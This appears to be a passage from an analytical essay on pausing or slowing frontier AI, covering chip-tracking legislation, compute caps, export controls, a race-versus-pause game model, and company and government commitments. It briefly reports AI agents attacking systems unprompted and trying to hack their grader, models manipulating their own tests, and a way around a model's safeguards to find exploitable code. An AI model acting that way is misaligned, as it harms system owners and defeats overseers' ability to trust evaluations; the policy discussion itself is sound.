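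Congress is close to requiring a basic version. The Chip Security Act would make exporters use some mechanism to check whether advanced chips have gone to forbidden destinations. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in an interview in MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). This is weak evidence about Nvidia's position, since Foster has nothing in writing and supports the bill, but the technique is simple enough that his account is believable.

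The bill would require less than the technology could provide. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, read the version that a House committee passed in March and found that location signals are only one of about four options (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among them and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Another option is "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman points out that nuclear inspections avoid this by being unpredictable. The requirement also covers only chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. China could not use it to check chips in the United States, which a treaty would also have to cover.

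Congressional leaders plan to add this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicts that President Trump would sign them, because he wants the military spending in the same bill.

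### When the same computation buys more

A fixed limit on computation restrains AI less as algorithms improve, and they improve quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale and uses it to estimate that algorithms improve about sixfold a year, while MIRI's draft assumes threefold. At the sixfold rate, a training run at MIRI's cap would, after two years, achieve what takes 36 times as much computation today, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After about two and a half years, it would match a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, the size above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report their training runs.

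More efficient training methods would weaken limits on small clusters even more. Sixteen undeclared chips now need five years to do a 10²⁴ FLOP training run. If methods became six times more efficient each year, then two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 50 days. Methods would probably improve more slowly under a halt, because researchers test new ones on large numbers of chips and the agreement would take most of those away. Nobody knows how much slower progress would be, so the people drafting a treaty can't rely on a slowdown.

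One reply is to lower the cap as methods improve, which MIRI's draft allows. The head of its technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both accepted it. A cap that fell sixfold a year would drop from 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²² in two years. To keep the same margin of safety, the limit on undeclared hardware would have to fall from sixteen chips to less than half of one, so inspectors would have to look for gaming computers. Lowering the cap can extend a halt by a year or two, but it can't sustain one for decades.

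MIRI also wants to stop research on better training methods. Research is harder to inspect than chips because it leaves little to count. A few people can work out a new training method on a whiteboard and email it abroad. Forbidden research is also hard to define, since the same mathematics may improve both a medical model and a general one.

Inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and about 70,000 people who attend the main conferences. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Developers of medium-sized models could be limited to methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in their code would be a sign of secret research. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could also have AI agents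 search a company's files for violations, which would help only if the researchers had recorded their work in files the agents could search.

I think these checks would slow open research a great deal, since most scientists want to publish, earn a living and obey the law.

A government laboratory with a few dozen trusted researchers would be much harder to catch. The checks are also designed for research done by people. If AI models can do it, inspectors have to know what the models on every large cluster are being used for, which Scher and colleagues say is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new model.

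The remaining reply is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. MIRI would prefer this, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Inspectors could instead test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if the results were worrying, which MIRI's draft allows for monitored runs. They would need tests hard enough to show that a model is still below the danger level, and fewer and fewer tests are. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that developers built harder tests for this purpose, but that by early 2026 models were becoming too capable for even those.

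There is also no agreed unit of AI capability to write into a treaty. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. A combined scale like that of Ho and colleagues can still give a useful warning that progress has suddenly sped up. But a legal limit needs a more defensible measure, because a company just over the limit will dispute the test. The most workable arrangement is probably to use a computation cap to select models for inspection, and tests to decide what happens next.

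### Export controls on China

Since 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, though it allows sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. One of the three bills before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and another would tighten the limits on chipmaking equipment.

Some chips get past the export controls. Besides MIRI's estimate of smuggled chips, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) mentions the case in its summary of an NBC report, and adds that in June the Commerce Department closed a possible loophole for exports through third countries. If the United States can't keep track of chips that its own companies sell, a treaty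 body would struggle too, although it would have the right to inspect sites in China, which American customs officers lack.

The controls have probably still held China back. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, argues that no other country can produce a frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses how inventive Chinese researchers have been with far less computing power. Both can be right, since a country short of chips may stay behind while learning to use each chip better. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

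Supporters say the lead gives America time to be careful. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and a rival can't copy the leader's methods, a rival with a tenth of the computing power needs about fifteen months to make up the difference, not the two years in Carlsmith's example. Those fifteen months would be valuable to alignment researchers only if American companies slowed down to use them, which the export bills don't require.

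Critics think the controls intensify the race. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Carnegie Endowment argues that the next advance in testing and safety may well come from China, and that both countries would gain from sharing such work, which is harder to arrange during a trade fight. The controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. American sales records don't cover chips made in Chinese factories, so controls that gain time now could make a later agreement harder to check.

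## Whether companies and governments would agree

Whether two rivals would sign an agreement and keep to it depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. A simple game-theory model shows which beliefs matter most to that decision, though its numbers are only illustrative.

Two players, who could be countries or companies, each choose to race or to pause. Leading is worth 100 to a player, and falling behind is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 60. If both race, each has an even chance of leading. If one or both race, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe, which is worth −100 to each player.

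A player who races while the other pauses expects 100 − 200p, which beats the 60 from a joint pause only if p is below 0.2. If both race, each expects 50 − 150p. A player who pauses while the other races expects −100p.

| What the players do | Your payoff if p is 10% | Your payoff if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| You race, your rival pauses | 80 | 40 |
| Both pause | 60 | 60 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |
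| You pause, your rival races | −10 | −30 |

When p is 10%, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both players race and get 35, although each would get 60 if both paused. When p is 30%, a player who expects the other to pause does better by pausing too, which makes the game a stag hunt like Carlsmith's. But racing is still the better choice against a rival who races, so a frightened player who distrusts the other side will race anyway. At 30%, pausing makes sense only for a player who is at least 64% sure that the other will pause. At 50%, that threshold falls to 29%.

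Verification can help even when neither side is very afraid. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability d, early enough for the other side to restart on equal terms. With p at 10%, cheating is then worth 80 − 45d. If d is above about 44%, that is less than the 60 from keeping the agreement, so the agreement would hold.

The result depends heavily on how much someone values a joint pause. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases soon might value it at 40 instead of 60, and would then race against a pauser unless p was above 30%. In the game, every race is also equally dangerous whoever is ahead, whereas many people in Washington and at the AI companies think the danger depends a great deal on who leads.

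### China and the United States

Cowen's premise that China would not join a pause is a guess about how Chinese leaders would fill in that table. Their public statements are mixed. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that can't safely accelerate without working brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither offered to stop training models, and the government has kept pushing Chinese industry to adopt AI quickly.

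Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than the officials. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and others met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is close to what the pessimists want, but the scientists can't commit the Chinese government to it.

More recent Chinese commentary is sceptical, largely because the proposal came from Anthropic. In June 2026, the company proposed that the leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, with checks on one another. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing three days before the proposal and released two new models five days after it. It also questions whether anyone could verify a pause, since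 AI companies can train models in private data centres and eight American technology firms had just agreed to put advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Chinese academics here have the same worry about secret American projects that Americans usually have about Chinese ones. Each side would therefore put little trust in the other's promise to pause, which at moderate levels of risk is enough to keep them racing.

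Developers might also go through several generations of models while diplomats negotiate, according to the analysis. This is a fair objection to a treaty that names particular models or abilities, but a weaker objection to a limit on chips, which change more slowly.

The American government has not asked for a pause either. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump acknowledged that frontier models carry national-security risks but relied on voluntary partnerships with the companies. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not limit training, but it gives officials in both countries a reason to agree on what counts as an incident.

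Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the U.S. and China could agree without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman proposes a conditional pause that would begin when warning signs appear. These might include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their own tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of chips. If safeguards were not keeping up, both countries would slow or stop specified work before anyone reached a dangerous ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that each country is better off complying.

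The game supports that reasoning, since an agreement can last even if inspectors often fail. But outsiders can count only one of those signs, the chips. Inspectors would need to be inside the companies to see how much research AI is doing. Some of the signs have arguably appeared already. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer. If he is right, the two governments would be negotiating over whether to brake immediately, which is much harder than agreeing now to brake later.

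In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a deterrent that would not require an agreement. They argue that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would be frightened enough to sabotage it. The rivals might start with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Every state would expect this and so would not try to dominate the others. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the game, the threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing while the other side pauses, even for a government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

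Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. David Abecassis of MIRI objected that deterrence needs a line that everyone understands, drawn early enough to act on, and a way to detect when a rival crosses it. Analysts at RAND doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a determined state and warned that it could start a war. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also inexact, because a nuclear power can still retaliate after a rival launches its missiles, while a saboteur has to strike before the rival succeeds, using intelligence that may be wrong. A government could easily find a large data centre, but not a new training method running inside it. The strategy therefore needs much of the same monitoring as a treaty, without a treaty's inspectors. It may still help bring about a treaty, because governments that fear each other's sabotage have a reason to accept inspections instead.

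### What companies promise

AI companies adopted conditional pauses in their own rules before any government did. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models whenever its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. The promise largely applied regardless of what competitors did, so Anthropic might have had to pause while a competitor raced, which is the worst outcome for a player in the game. Other leading companies wrote similar policies.

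The promises have weakened, much as one would expect from the game. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company used the same reasoning in its June proposal, warning that a unilateral slowdown could leave less cautious developers ahead and make everyone less safe.

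### The dispute about stopping alone

Pessimists disagree about whether a company should stop alone. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander criticised what he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that safety-minded companies should halt, their employees should quit, and safety-minded countries should restrict AI, whether or not anyone follows. Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on his blog, makes fun of opponents who answer every proposal for a mutual pause as if it were a unilateral one. But he thinks a mutual pause probably won't happen, so he proposes a fallback called Plan C. The most careful companies would build up a lead and, just before AI became really dangerous, use it for a joint version of the surgical pause from the 2023 debate. A careful company that stopped now would not have the lead this plan requires.

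The economics blogger Nicholas Decker agrees. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, he argues that safety takes money and time, which only companies with a lead can spare.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends a more limited kind of unilateral pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company would stop training frontier models, announce that it had done so, and move the staff to alignment work and products. If nobody else paused, it would start training again. Irving points out that one company can define a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than writing a definition for everyone. He also argues that a conditional promise ("we will pause if you do") is not simply easier to get, because a company that makes one has to act later on ambiguous evidence about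 what its competitors are doing, which companies seldom do.

In the game, this disagreement depends on how much a company loses if it pauses and others don't follow. If p is 30%, a joint race is worth 5 to each player and a joint pause 60. If a failed attempt sets the company back a few weeks and loses it another 5 points, the attempt is worth making when the chance that others follow is above about 8%. If the company instead loses its place in the race and ends up with −30, the chance has to be about 39%. Irving has the better argument for a short pause by a company with a comfortable lead, and Alexander has the better argument against quitting for good. Irving's plan still faces the problem of ambiguous evidence, because the company must decide whether its competitors have really followed.

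Alexander's critics also attack the fallback. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it amounts to the openly nationalist case for racing, which holds that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good side, and so we must build it first. Every competitor can reason this way, and if they all do, they all race. Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that failing to get a mutual deal is no reason to surrender, just as a critic of war would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. Pace prefers the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the government before a drug cartel does, and he thinks a government should arrest both groups.

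A company that builds frontier models speeds up the race by taking part, whereas Ukraine did not choose its war. This difference supports Pace's position. But his government has police who can arrest both groups, and nobody can yet arrest every AI developer in the world.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander's main point that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that. He expects reasonable forms of stopping and speaking out to help even then. In one suggestive case, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI, and days later Amodei publicly called for a slower pace. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused the call, and Amodei gave other reasons.

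### What governments have done so far

American lawmakers have mostly required companies to disclose risks and rarely given anyone the power to stop a model. California came closest with SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by size instead of by how risky their use was.

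A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and follow them, report on the risks of new models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. These rules make promises like the Responsible Scaling Policy partly enforceable. But a company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

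The federal government then showed that it could shut down a model in an evening. On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House imposed export controls that took both offline for at least a week. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173* (2026), officials were reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had reported to them. A user could ask Fable to fix code, learn where the code was weak, and then exploit the weaknesses. Mowshowitz writes that two older models found the same weaknesses, and that no developer could meet the demand to fix the problem, because a model that can repair code can also find the flaws in it.

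This is strong evidence that governments can slow AI down at least somewhat, but weaker evidence that they would do it well. The officials had no agreed test for when the halt should end, a problem Cowen also saw in the 2023 letter. They also halted only the use of two models from one company, over hacking, while its competitors carried on. A pause meant to prevent extinction would have to cover training, include the competitors, and last much longer.

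### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than a thousand people who work in the AI industry signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier". James Pethokoukis, an economics writer who favours faster AI progress, discussed it in *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026). He doubted the government would do much, citing its record on social media, political polarisation, competition with China and AI's enormous benefits. He also did not expect profit-seeking companies to slow down on their own. But he thought the signatories understood their collective-action problem, and he accepted that their warnings might produce a slowdown.

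Amodei made his own appeal in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Besides the acceleration, he was worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because there was little to learn from the models of the time, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

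Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that companies would need the government's help with some kinds of coordination, which may otherwise be illegal. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

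Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether companies should police themselves at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position does suit the leader best. The companies behind should therefore be the hardest to persuade, so the approval of two competitors is some evidence that companies would agree to slow down, though approving an essay requires little of them.

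Two weeks later, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them binding. Better audits would help with verification, but the accord lets the companies set the pace of development.

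Amodei went further on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government stop a company from training a dangerous model, using it internally or releasing it. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. The plan would also leave states free to pass stronger rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and Mowshowitz supports both provisions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

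In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay those milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if kept up throughout. The company is also putting off one large training run by six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians from an uncertain model. Even if the true delays were twice as long, the proposed law would fall short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, unless regulators lengthened the wait or used their power to block models.

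Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that careful companies can make the risk very small, and that authoritarian states must not win the race. In the game, he is a player with a low p, provided the right people lead and take enough care. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate a deal such as Plan A. If China was determined to race regardless, he would have America resume as slowly as it safely could. His proposal is Irving's pause carried out by a country, but a failed attempt would do more harm because it would use up part of the national lead.

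David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors more than itself. In June, he had accused the company of using fear to suppress cheaper open models. Mandatory audits and licensed testers do cost a small company proportionally more. But a waiting period that begins when a company develops a much stronger model would mainly affect the leading companies, including Anthropic. Whether or not Sacks is right about the motive, his view matters for political feasibility because Trump listens to him and would have to sign the law. Trump would also have to sign a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want a ban instead of a slower pace.

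The public is more receptive than the White House. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast. People can believe that because they worry about jobs, data centres or faked videos, without ever thinking about extinction. It is also much easier to agree with than foreign inspectors in American data centres, limits on what scientists may study, or a halt that lasts for decades. A treaty would need the votes of 67 senators, and the poll doesn't show how many people would vote against a senator because of how that senator voted on it.
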